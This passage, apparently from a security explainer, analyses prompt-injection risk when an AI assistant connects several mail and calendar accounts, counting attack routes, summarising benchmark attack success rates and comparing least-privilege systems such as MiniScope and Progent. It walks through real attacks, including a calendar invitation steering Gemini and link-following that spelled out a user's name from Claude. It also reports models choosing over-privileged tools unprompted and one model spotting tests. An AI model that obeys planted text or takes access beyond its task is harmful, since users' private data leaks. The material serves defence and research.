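3. An assistant that follows planted text can use all the access it holds, and not only its access to the source where the text arrived.
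4. Adding a source therefore raises the risk to everything the user has connected.

Each step in this argument can fail. A calendar that only the user can write to doesn't give attackers a place to plant instructions. The best models follow planted instructions far less often than they did in 2025. Whether text in one account can affect another depends on the product. In ChatGPT it can, at least in principle, because one conversation can draw on several accounts.

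### Counting the routes

To steal data through an assistant, an attacker needs a source they can write to, a private source the assistant can read, and an action that sends the data out. An assistant with w sources that outsiders can write to, s private sources and x actions that send data out has w × s × x possible routes for theft, because an attacker can combine any of the three.

In an account with mail and a calendar, outsiders can add text to the inbox by sending email and to the calendar by sending invitations. Both hold private data, which the assistant can leak by sending an email or creating an event that other people see. An attack route combines one entry point, one source of private data and one way to send the data out, so this account has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 routes. In one, an invitation makes the assistant read the user's email and forward it. Miggo's attack on Gemini used another,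 in which an invitation made Gemini read the user's calendar and copy private data into a new event.

If the user connects a second such account to the same conversation, there are four of each and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 routes. With account separation, meaning that content from one account could neither steer actions nor reach data in the other, there would be 8 + 8 = 16 routes. The other 48 all cross between the accounts, for example when a message to the personal inbox makes the assistant forward something from the work inbox. For someone with four accounts, like the Android Authority writer with the morning briefing, there would be 512 routes without separation and 32 with it.

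A secondary calendar usually adds fewer routes, and the number depends on who can write to it and who can read it.

| Added to one account with mail and a main calendar | w | s | x | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| A calendar that only the user can see | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| A subscribed list of football fixtures | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| The user's own running log, published on the web | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
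| A shared family calendar | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| A second account, joined to the first | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |

The running log adds a way out for stolen data only if the assistant can add entries to it.

PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications*, a security vendor's guide, covers the same three ingredients for each common connector: what outsiders can write, what is sensitive and what the assistant can do. PromptArmor also warns that the assistant's built-in features count. Web browsing adds one to w, because any page may contain planted text, and one to x, because a website's owner can log every address the assistant requests from it. With browsing, one account has 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 routes and two joined accounts have 5 × 4 × 5 = 100.

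An AI assistant can leak a user's data by reading web pages. Simon Willison (2026), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes an attack on Claude by Ayush Paul. Anthropic had restricted which addresses Claude could open, so an attacker couldn't tell it to visit one that contained the user's secrets. But Claude could still follow links on a page it had already opened. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to find the user's profile by following the links to spell the user's name. The sequence of page requests revealed the name, and the attack also extracted the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped Claude from following such links.

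### Why the count is not a probability

Going from eight routes to 64 does not make a theft eight times as likely. All the routes pass through the same model, and a model that ignores a planted instruction in an email will often ignore the same words in an invitation. An attacker also needs only one route that works, so a second way to send out stolen data is of little use if the first is open. Counting routes also gives equal weight to an inbox that thousands of strangers can write to and a calendar shared by a family of four.

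Suppose, using invented figures, that an assistant reads 10 planted messages a year in each account and follows 1% of them, and that each success costs the user $1,000 for every account the attacker can reach. One account then has an expected loss of 10 × 0.01 × $1,000 = $100 a year, and two accounts kept separate have a combined expected loss of $200. If the two accounts are joined, the assistant still reads 20 planted messages a year, but each success reaches both accounts, so the expected loss is 20 × 0.01 × $2,000 = $400.

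Joining the accounts doubles the expected loss compared with separating them, while it quadruples the number of routes. The chance that some attack succeeds is the same in both cases, because the same 20 messages arrive, but a successful attacker gets more when the accounts are joined. With n similar accounts, expected loss grows in proportion to n² if they are joined and to n if they are separate.

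Both calculations leave out some kinds of harm. An attacker who only wants to delete meetings, or to make a fake invoice look urgent in a summary, doesn't need an outward action. Routes can also chain together. Willison reports an attack by Håkon Måløy on Microsoft's Copilot for Word that used hidden instructions in a source document. Copilot copied the instructions into the document it was drafting, and they could spread again if someone else used that document with Copilot. An assistant that writes to shared calendars could in principle pass on planted text in the same way.

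### The confused deputy

The idea that a misled program acts with all its access is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. Tymshare also kept its billing records in that directory.

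One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed that name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in the directory. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy argues that it would be unfair to blame the compiler's code, which was correct when its programmers wrote it. The problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify which to use for a particular file. Tymshare first added a command for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that identify a file and grant the right to use it. A customer would have to give the compiler a token for the output file, and no customer would have one for the billing records.

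An assistant with two accounts is in a similar position, because it holds a credential for each and reads text from many people who have neither credential. Switchboard makes the model name the account for every email, which helps prevent accidental mix-ups. It doesn't protect against an attacker, who can put the account's name in the planted text, just as Tymshare's customer supplied the name of the billing file.

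Security researchers use this comparison even though it is imperfect, since the compiler did exactly what its code specified, whereas a model may or may not follow a planted instruction. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of web security, places prompt injection in the same category as confused-deputy attacks. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarizes what Johann Rehberger calls the AI kill chain. A prompt injection creates a confused deputy, which then calls tools without a person's approval.

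A misled assistant can use its access only to the extent that controls outside the model allow. In *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI distinguishes an agent's "reachable surface", the data, actions and destinations open to it, from its "effective blast radius", the harm still possible once controls have taken effect. A second account always enlarges the reachable surface, but it enlarges the blast radius by less if, for example, the user has to approve every email. OpenAI also points out that approving an email doesn't change the fact that the agent has already read sensitive data, and that the data may leave by another permitted path.

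### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) gave a widely cited warning never to combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. These correspond to s, w and x in the route count, so a quick check is whether at least one of them is zero.

An assistant that can read and send email from one mailbox already meets all three conditions of Willison's test, because it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can send data out. Connecting more mailboxes doesn't change the result, so the test doesn't measure the added harm when a theft would reach two accounts instead of one.

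Counting attack routes is more useful when a new connection supplies something an attack was missing. Each route combines a source that outsiders can write to, a source of private data, and a way to send that data out. Suppose an employer lets an assistant read a folder of internal documents that no outsider can write to, and gives it no way to send anything, so there are no routes. If the user adds a personal account with mail and a calendar, outsiders can write to two sources, the assistant can read private data from three, and it can send data out in two ways. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 routes, 4 of which lead to the employer's documents. PromptArmor gives a business example in which an assistant can read a company's internal articles and can also read and answer customer support tickets. A customer could plant an instruction in a ticket and receive a confidential article as the reply.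 An administrator who checked only the connection to the internal articles would have found nothing wrong with it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
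- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

Meta's third property is wider than Willison's because it includes changes of state, such as deleting an event, even when nothing leaks. But Meta's rule is more permissive in one respect, since it allows an agent to have all three properties if a person approves its actions or another reliable check supervises it. A session here means one context window, the text the model can currently read, so starting a new session removes anything planted earlier.

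Meta gives the example of a spam message that tells an email assistant to collect private emails and forward them. A developer could stop this in any of three ways. The assistant could process only messages from trusted senders. It could run without access to real private data, though it would then be useful mainly for testing. Or it could send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

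Meta's rule gives almost the same answer as Willison's for a second mailbox. An assistant that can send email from one mailbox already has A, B and C, so it should have needed supervision before the second was added. If the assistant can only read and summarize, it has A and B, and adding more mailboxes doesn't break the rule. This seems right for theft, as long as the assistant really has no way to send data out. Meta accepts that the rule doesn't cover false statements in an answer, which is the harm Barracuda's phishing messages were meant to cause, and that users may approve a warning without reading it. It also concedes that the rule is a poor fit for background processes, where asking a person is disruptive. A task that runs whenever an email arrives is one such process.

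The two rules correct the common mistake of treating the first account as safe and the second as the risky one. Neither rule was meant to measure how much risk a second account adds, and the confused deputy problem is the better guide to that.

### How often models follow planted text

Researchers measure resistance to prompt injection by attack success rate, the share of attempted injections that make the assistant do what the attacker wanted in a given test. AgentDojo, an early standard test from 2024, has 629 security cases and 97 tasks in simulated office, chat, travel and banking accounts. Its original scores are outdated, partly because the models have changed and partly because the researchers wrote the attack texts in advance.

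A determined attacker rewrites a message that fails and tries again. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains how the company imitates this. An attacking model writes a prompt injection, the assistant under test returns a score for how close the injection came to working, and the attacking model uses the score to improve the next version. Google then tests the result on many conversation histories that the attacking model has not seen. Google argues that weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is.

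How well a defense appears to work can depend on the attack used to test it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a test program that continuously runs adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. According to SecurityBrief, the simpler defenses Google tried did well against basic attacks but worse against adaptive ones. Google DeepMind (2025) then trained Gemini on examples its automated attacker had produced, which lowered the attacks' success rate without much effect on ordinary tasks.

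Developers now publish much more detailed figures, and 2026 brought large improvements. Many come from a benchmark by the AI security firm Gray Swan.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
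| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, in Anthropic's comparison | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | OpenAI's own indirect tests | Average rate | 3.77% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan, reported by Google | Not stated | 0.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (October 2026) | Gray Swan, reported by Google | Not stated | 0% |

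The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which also reports attack success rates as high as 92% against some rival models at the time. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that the Opus 5 benchmark used 1,130 different attacks in 28 scenarios, covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces.

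Test conditions can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of first attempts worked, and by the 200th attempt attackers had broken through in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards. Digital Applied (2026) reports improved coding results, with adaptive-attack success rates of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8 at 200 attempts per scenario. But coding scores are of little help in choosing an assistant for email and calendars.

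Software around the model can help too. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of 3.7% for Opus 5 alone when it controls a web browser. With two added layers, one that scans incoming text and one that blocks dangerous actions, no attack worked in any of 129 scenarios. Sonnet 5, normally the weaker model, did better than Opus 5 without those layers, at 0.93%.

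TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's results for two kinds of attack. When a user typed the malicious instruction directly, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 0.05% of the time. When the instruction was in material that a tool returned, such as an email or web page, it failed 3.77% of the time, and two other versions of GPT-5.6 failed 2.94% and 3.32% of the time. Only the second kind resembles a planted calendar invitation. TechRepublic notes that these percentages describe OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use.

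Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports scores for the two newest Gemini models, 0% for Carbon and 0.7% for Argon. Carbon's score is the best in the table, but Google is releasing that model first to selected cyber defenders. Argon's score is also low, and thezvi's newsletter post *Gemini 4 Argon* calls its resistance world class, but notes that it recognizes tests much more often than earlier Gemini models. This might make Argon more careful in tests than with a real inbox, though the evidence is mixed on how much it affects the scores.

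Even if every attack in a test fails, a real one might succeed. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n. For 129 scenarios, that limit is 2.3%. Willison describes a larger test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in the company's coding tool, which gives a limit of 0.4%. Both limits assume that the test attacks are as good as real ones. In August 2026, shortly after the Trajectory Labs results, Rehberger reported an attack on the same coding tool that worked about 80% of the time. It tricked Claude into running a malicious file without giving it any instruction to follow, so it wasn't strictly a prompt injection, but the harm to the user would have been the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that observing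 no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

Fernando Irarrázaval ran the closest public test to a real inbox, a challenge that Willison also covers. About 2,000 people tried to make an OpenClaw assistant reveal a secret by emailing it. The assistant ran on Opus 4.6, with written instructions never to reveal credentials or run commands because of an email. Nobody had succeeded after 6,000 attempts, though Google had suspended the account for receiving too much mail. By the same calculation as above, the success rate for attacks of that kind was probably below 0.05%.

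That result is surprisingly good for a model that failed so often in graphical tests. The participants may have been less skilled than Gray Swan's attackers, and an assistant told to expect attacks by email has an advantage over one checking a user's schedule. Willison took the result as a sign that the labs' training works, but still advised against using an assistant where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

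None of these tests compared one connected account with two. They measure how often a model follows planted text, but not whether that rate changes when the text is in one account and its instructions involve another. A model might treat a request to move data between accounts as more suspicious, or as ordinary if its user does that every day.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

Working 99% of the time is good enough for most software, but not for a security control, because attackers look for the other 1%. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* about any access control that relies on a language model. Attackers can search for wording that gets through, and developers can't prove that none exists. Willison similarly criticizes filters sold as stopping 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade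 in web security.

If each of n attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 100, that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At the same p, the chance of at least one success first exceeds 50% on the 69th attempt.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
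|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.2% | 2.0% | 18% | 86% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3.77% | 32% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Emails and invitations cost almost nothing to send, so an attacker who has picked a target can easily make 100 attempts. But each one has to get past the spam filter and be among the messages the assistant reads. A second inbox gives the attacker another place to try, possibly with a weaker filter.

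Real attempts are not independent, however, and the formula's predictions are higher than the published rates. In Gray Swan's test, 4.7% of single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded. The formula predicts 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. For Opus 5, with a rate of 0.2% per attempt, the formula predicts 3.0% after 15 attempts, and the measured rate was 2.0%.

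This is probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If an attack works 2% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the rest, the average rate is 1%. After 100 attempts, the attacker will have succeeded in about 87% of the vulnerable scenarios and none of the others, or about 43% overall. So the simple formula overstates the risk for users on average and understates it for those with a vulnerable setup, who have no easy way to tell that they are vulnerable.

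An attacker who learns from each failure raises the risk instead, since the tenth attempt may be much better than the first. The formula is most useful as a warning against reading 1% as "almost never". It doesn't forecast the risk for any particular user.

### Objections to the argument

A second account adds few new attackers if the people who can write to it can already write to the first. Colleagues may know a user's personal address, and clients may have both addresses. This overlap weakens the first step of the argument, and for some users it removes most of that step. If nobody new can write to the second account's inbox or calendar, w can reasonably stay at 2, which gives 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 routes instead of 64.

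That is still twice as many as with separated accounts, because a planted message can now reach the data in both. Two addresses known to the same people may also be protected differently. For example, a company's filter might quarantine an invitation that a personal account accepts. The objection is stronger for a shared family calendar, because the few people who can edit it can usually email the user anyway.

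The improvement in models is a more serious objection. In Anthropic's comparison, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, while the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%, ten times that of Opus 5. In the earlier example with invented figures, connecting a second account only quadrupled the expected loss. Someone with two accounts and a resistant model may therefore be safer than someone with one account and a less resistant one, and the choice of assistant could matter more than the number of connections.

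For a given model, connecting another account still adds risk, and users don't always know which model is handling a request. Developers also don't rely on training alone. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* says that no detector catches every injection attempt, and describes fixed rules outside the model that limit which web addresses Gemini can open or send information to. If injection success rates keep falling as they did in 2026, the second step of the argument could become too weak to matter for everyday tasks. Current figures don't support that conclusion for an assistant that can send email without asking.

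Most people are not targets. Nobody seems to have measured how often ordinary users receive planted instructions, but the small number of confirmed victims suggests it is rare. Suppose an attacker targets one user in 1,000 each year and makes 10 attempts per connected account, each with a 1% chance of success. The yearly risk of a successful attack is then about 1 in 10,000 with one account and 1 in 5,500 with two. The second account nearly doubles the risk, but many people would accept either risk for an assistant that finds all their appointments.

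The objection is much weaker for executives, journalists and anyone who approves payments, because attackers have a reason to target them. It would also be weaker for everyone else if criminals sent planted text in bulk. If 1 in 100 of the 740,000 malicious invitations that Check Point counted in early October had carried an instruction to an assistant with the right tools, and 0.2% of those had worked, about 15 users would have lost data even though no one had targeted them individually.

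## Least privilege: matching access to the task

A user can lower the risk from a connected account by limiting the assistant's access to it, without disconnecting it. The idea dates at least to 1975, when Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed least privilege among eight principles for designing secure computer systems. They wanted every program and user to work with only the privileges the job requires, to limit the damage from an accident or error. Tymshare's compiler, which could overwrite the billing records, had more privileges than its job required.

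AI agents rarely meet this standard, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026). General-purpose agents handle many kinds of task, choose their tools while they work and read untrusted text, which makes it hard to say in advance what access they need.

### Granting access before the task is known

Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with Android apps. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can choose permissions to match, and others can inspect the code to see whether it needs them. An agent's permissions can only be worked out from the request the user types. Suppose the user asks it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track problems in their code. The right policy lets the agent only open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write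 anything in GitLab.

Something has to change the policy between the two requests, and by then the agent may have read planted text in the issue. Clearing the agent's context before setting a new policy is secure, but it also erases the conversation so far.

A user who links a calendar grants permission scopes before asking the first question, so the developer has to guess whether the user will want to find a free hour, move a meeting or invite ten people. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that people value agents for their flexibility, which tempts developers to give agents many tools and credentials at the start.

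A developer can limit access in four ways:

- Sources: which accounts, calendars or folders the assistant can reach.
- Actions: whether it can read, create, change, delete or send.
- Fields: how much of each item it receives, such as an event's times without its description.
- Duration: whether access lasts for one tool call, one conversation or until the user revokes it.

Limiting access in one way doesn't limit it in others. An assistant limited to reading one calendar may still read every description on it for years. *CreepScope* (2026) similarly distinguishes authorizing each call correctly from keeping access minimal over time.

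Limits also need enforcing when the assistant acts. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several frameworks for building agents. The frameworks restricted which tools a model could use, but by default did not check whether each call was authorized. With those defaults, a model given an email tool for writing to the user's colleagues can also write to a stranger.

### Finding a time that suits both calendars

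Suppose a user asks an assistant to find an hour on Tuesday when their personal and work calendars are both free. The table compares three of the Google scopes that would let the assistant answer.

| Scope | Access | Finds a free hour | Names the conflicting event | Books the meeting | Admits outsiders' text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| calendar.events | View and edit events on all calendars | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
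| calendar.events.readonly | View events on all calendars | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| calendar.freebusy | View availability | Yes | No | No | No |

For a free/busy query, the assistant's software sends Google a time range and the calendars to check. Google's *Freebusy* shows that the reply lists each calendar's busy periods, with only a start and an end for each. It includes no titles, descriptions, locations or guests.

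A user's personal calendar might be booked from 10:00 to 11:00 and from 14:00 to 15:00, and their work calendar from 9:00 to 10:30 and from 13:00 to 14:00. The user is then busy from 9:00 to 11:00 and from 13:00 to 15:00, so the first hour free on both calendars starts at 11:00. Ordinary software can work this out before the language model receives any calendar data.

For this question, an outsider whose invitation lands on the calendar might make 11:00 look busy but can't use the calendar to give the model instructions. The software still needs to check for errors, because Google may return a "not found" error for a calendar. An assistant that treated that error as an empty calendar would wrongly offer the whole day.

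With only free/busy access, however, the assistant can't tell the user what is happening at ten. It can't distinguish a dentist's appointment from a reminder to water the plants, so it can't suggest which one to move, and it can't allow for travel because it doesn't see locations. Events that the user has marked as "free" won't appear. The assistant would also need write permission to book the hour.

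Companies already offer scheduling on these terms. Cronofy, which connects other companies' software to calendars, has a free/busy mode that uses a closely related scope, calendar.events.freebusy, along with read access to the list of calendars. One drawback, according to Cronofy's *Changes to Free/Busy Access*, is that customers can't use the integrated option for Google Meet or Microsoft Teams, although Zoom links work as usual.

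Letting the model read the list of calendars slightly weakens the protection, because the owner of a shared calendar chooses its name and could hide an instruction in it. Calendar names are short, but an instruction in an event title, which is also short, was enough to steer Gemini in 2025. The software can avoid this by showing the model labels such as "work" and "personal" instead of the calendars' names.

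An assistant could also start with free/busy access and ask for more only when the user wants to know what the conflict is. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) explains that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, recommends this approach.

### What ChatGPT requests

In August 2026, Notebookcheck reported that ChatGPT requests gmail.modify, calendar.events and read-only access to contacts. OpenAI's *适用于 ChatGPT 的 Google 应用*, the Chinese version of its help page on Google data, confirms those scopes and lists another, under Google Calendar, for reading Google Meet data such as recordings and transcripts. The gmail.modify scope lets an app read, write and send email, and do almost anything else in the mailbox except permanently delete a message without first moving it to the trash.

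That is far more than an assistant needs to find a free hour on Tuesday. Users can connect Calendar and leave out Gmail, but OpenAI requires them to approve every permission requested for the apps they choose. Organizations have finer control because their administrators can disable particular actions, and ChatGPT then requests only the scopes the remaining actions need.

There is a reasonable argument for asking once for broad access. Someone who finds a free hour often wants to book it, and a second consent screen would interrupt them. If a task triggered by an email at 3 a.m. needed new permission, it would have to wait until the user woke up. Frequent requests can also teach people to approve without reading, so one broad request that they consider carefully may protect them better than many narrow ones. Missing permissions also cause errors, and OpenAI warns that ChatGPT can't always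 tell which scope was blocked.

Google instead advises developers to request the narrowest possible scope, and says users are more willing to grant access that is limited and clearly described. An assistant could still ask only once, on a single screen that lets the user choose between free/busy times, reading and editing. Only people who want the assistant to book meetings would need to allow editing.

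*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, December 2025) compared the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude requested with the least their connectors needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 methods, the individual operations a service offers to other software, when scopes covering 32 would have been enough. Its Google Calendar connector requested scopes covering 12 methods when it needed only 5. At the time, ChatGPT advertised only read functions for both services, but the permissions also let it change and delete emails and events. Claude's Gmail and Calendar connectors requested no more than they needed.

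ChatGPT has since gained functions that write to Gmail and Calendar, so it now uses more of the access it was already requesting. By this measure, adding functions can make a connector less over-privileged even though the user's task hasn't changed. Someone who only wants to find free hours would have granted either assistant more access than that task requires.

### MiniScope: the fewest scopes for a plan

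Zhu and colleagues built MiniScope, a system that waits for a request before granting an agent any access. When the user asks for something, the agent submits a plan of the calls it would make, and MiniScope finds a minimal set of scopes that allows them. The user can allow any new scope once, for the session or permanently, or refuse it.

Nobody has to write the policy by hand. MiniScope reads each service's public documentation to find which methods each scope allows. One scope counts as broader than another if it allows all the same methods and some extra ones. MiniScope then gives each scope v a cost, which is the number of methods it allows, and a variable x that is 1 if the scope is selected and 0 if it isn't. It minimizes

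Σ cost(v) × x(v)

on the condition that the selected scopes cover every call in the plan. Scopes the user has already granted stay selected, so MiniScope only looks for the cheapest additions.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the narrowest access overall. Suppose a plan needs two calls, and each scope has a weight that reflects how broad it is. One scope allows the first call and has weight 2, another allows the second and has weight 3, and a third allows both and has weight 4. Choosing call by call gives a total weight of 5, while the third scope alone gives 4. Such choices are common in Google Calendar, where 24 of the 37 methods can be reached through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

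Software outside the model checks each call against the scopes the user has granted. It adds the user's real credential only if the call is allowed, so the agent never holds that credential.

Zhu and colleagues found that when language models chose the scopes instead of MiniScope, commercial models picked the minimum 70–83% of the time and open models 20–34%. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on the user's habits. A user who always chose "Always allow" had to confirm only the first few requests, but the agent then kept all the access it had been given.

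MiniScope guarantees that no call goes beyond the permissions granted. The MiniScope paper doesn't measure how many attacks the system stops or how many tasks agents complete with it. In one example, an email about a film night contains an instruction for the agent to delete the message after replying. Deleting requires a broader scope, so MiniScope asks the user, who can refuse. But once the user has allowed the agent to send email, a planted instruction to send a copy to a stranger would need no new permission.

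The number of methods a scope allows is also a poor measure of its sensitivity. In MiniScope's map of Google Calendar, the scope for reading events on public calendars ranks as broader than the scope for reading events on all calendars, because it allows more methods. Most users would rank them the other way around. A system that minimizes this number could therefore request access to private events when access to public ones would be enough. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* also notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the minimum set of scopes is unique. Two sets could tie on this measure while exposing different data.

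### Progent: rules for each tool call

A narrower rule can let the agent email only one person. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose rules cover a tool's inputs as well as its name. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Users, developers and employers can add fixed rules that the model can't override. Ordinary software checks each tool call and blocks any the rules don't allow.

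In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first rules allow only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack, so the model proposes rules that allow the agent to read recent emails, look up the Slack name and post a message. After the agent finds the name, the rules allow posts only to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. No rule allows sending email, so the software blocks the call, but the agent can still post the summary.

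The model that writes the rules might also follow planted text. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that can prove logical statements, to compare the old rules with the proposed ones. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A policy change needs approval if it would allow any call that the old policy blocked. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of changes needed approval.

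With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark with planted instructions, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as without Progent.

These results came from a setup that approved every change automatically, to imitate a careless user. They therefore depended more on the model writing sensible rules than on the solver's guarantee, which helps only if someone refuses a bad change. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion of them, the attack success rate fell to 0%. That result may not hold against adaptive attacks, because AgentDojo's attack texts are fixed.

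*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that text planted in a tool's result could lead Progent to relax its rules. The solver detects such a change, but an approver who always says yes would still let it through. Progent also doesn't protect against attacks that change only the text of an answer, because such attacks don't need a forbidden tool call.

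### AC4A and Conseca

*The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (Kunkel and Doosthosseini, 2026) explains that AC4A gives an agent permissions over specific resources and actions, whereas many systems allow access to all of a service or none of it. This kind of control could let a user give an assistant access to the family calendar but not the others. None of the three Google scopes compared above allows this.

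Conseca, which Lillian Tsai and Eugene Bagdasarian proposed in 2025, is closer to Progent. A language model writes a policy for each request using only trusted information, so planted text can't influence the policy. A person can check the policy, and ordinary software enforces it. The disadvantage is that some legitimate tasks depend on details found only in untrusted text, like the request in Alice's email for a Slack summary.

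It's hard to say which of these systems works best. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate them, and recommends measuring wrongly blocked calls, delay and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented. MiniScope's tests covered delay and user effort, while Progent's focused on attacks and completed tasks.

### Models that choose broader tools

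Broad permissions would matter less if models reliably used the narrowest tool for each task. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether they do. It illustrates the problem with a calendar question that a calendar-reading tool can answer, but for which an agent might use a tool that also searches email and files.

The researchers created 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, such as business, healthcare and coding. Each gave the model a task and six tools that could each complete it, three of which had more privilege than the others. The first call to a lower-privilege tool always failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and a second call to the same tool worked. The model had up to five turns. It failed the test if it used a higher-privilege tool before trying all three lower-privilege tools.

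Six of the 11 models failed in more than 30% of scenarios. The failure rate was 64.9% for the small open model Qwen3-8B, just under 10% for GPT-5.2 and about 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose the extra privilege with no attacker involved.

Temporary errors caused most of GPT-5.2's failures. It chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. If an assistant has several ways to find a message, a brief Gmail outage might similarly lead it to choose one with higher privileges.

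The most relevant category for inboxes and calendars is reading more data than the task needs, where failure rates ranged from 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 54.5% for Qwen3-8B. Newer models may do better, but models differ so much that it is risky for a developer to assume good behavior without testing.

Yang and colleagues then tried instructions and training on small Qwen models. They told the models to prefer low-privilege tools, avoid unnecessary permissions and retry at the same privilege level before moving up. This reduced the problem, but the effect weakened after a tool failed, when it mattered most.

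Ordinary safety training was little help, because refusing harmful requests is a different skill from choosing a tool with only the access a harmless task needs. One method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behavior from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's use of over-privileged tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A second model improved on both tests, though its over-privileged tool use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%.

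Training aimed directly at tool choice worked better. The models learned first from worked examples, then from rewards. They earned 1 point for finishing with lower-privilege tools alone, earned 0.3 points for using a broader tool only after trying every lower-privilege one, and lost 1 point for using a broader tool too early. Qwen3-8B's failure rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no change in its general knowledge and math scores.

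The training scenarios had the same design as the test but reused none of its cases, so the gain could be smaller with real tools. Human reviewers had also removed scenarios in which it was unclear which tool had more privilege. Real permissions are often less clear, as the ranking of Google's calendar scopes shows. Even under these simplified conditions, the model still overreached in about a quarter of cases, so it needs limits it can't override.

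### Why read-only access is not enough

Read-only access prevents some serious harms. An assistant that can't write to an account can't delete its meetings or forward its email, and it couldn't have created the calendar event that exposed private meetings in Miggo's attack on Gemini.

However, an assistant with read-only access still reads any instructions that attackers plant in event descriptions and emails, so the fake-invoice attack that Barracuda described would still work.

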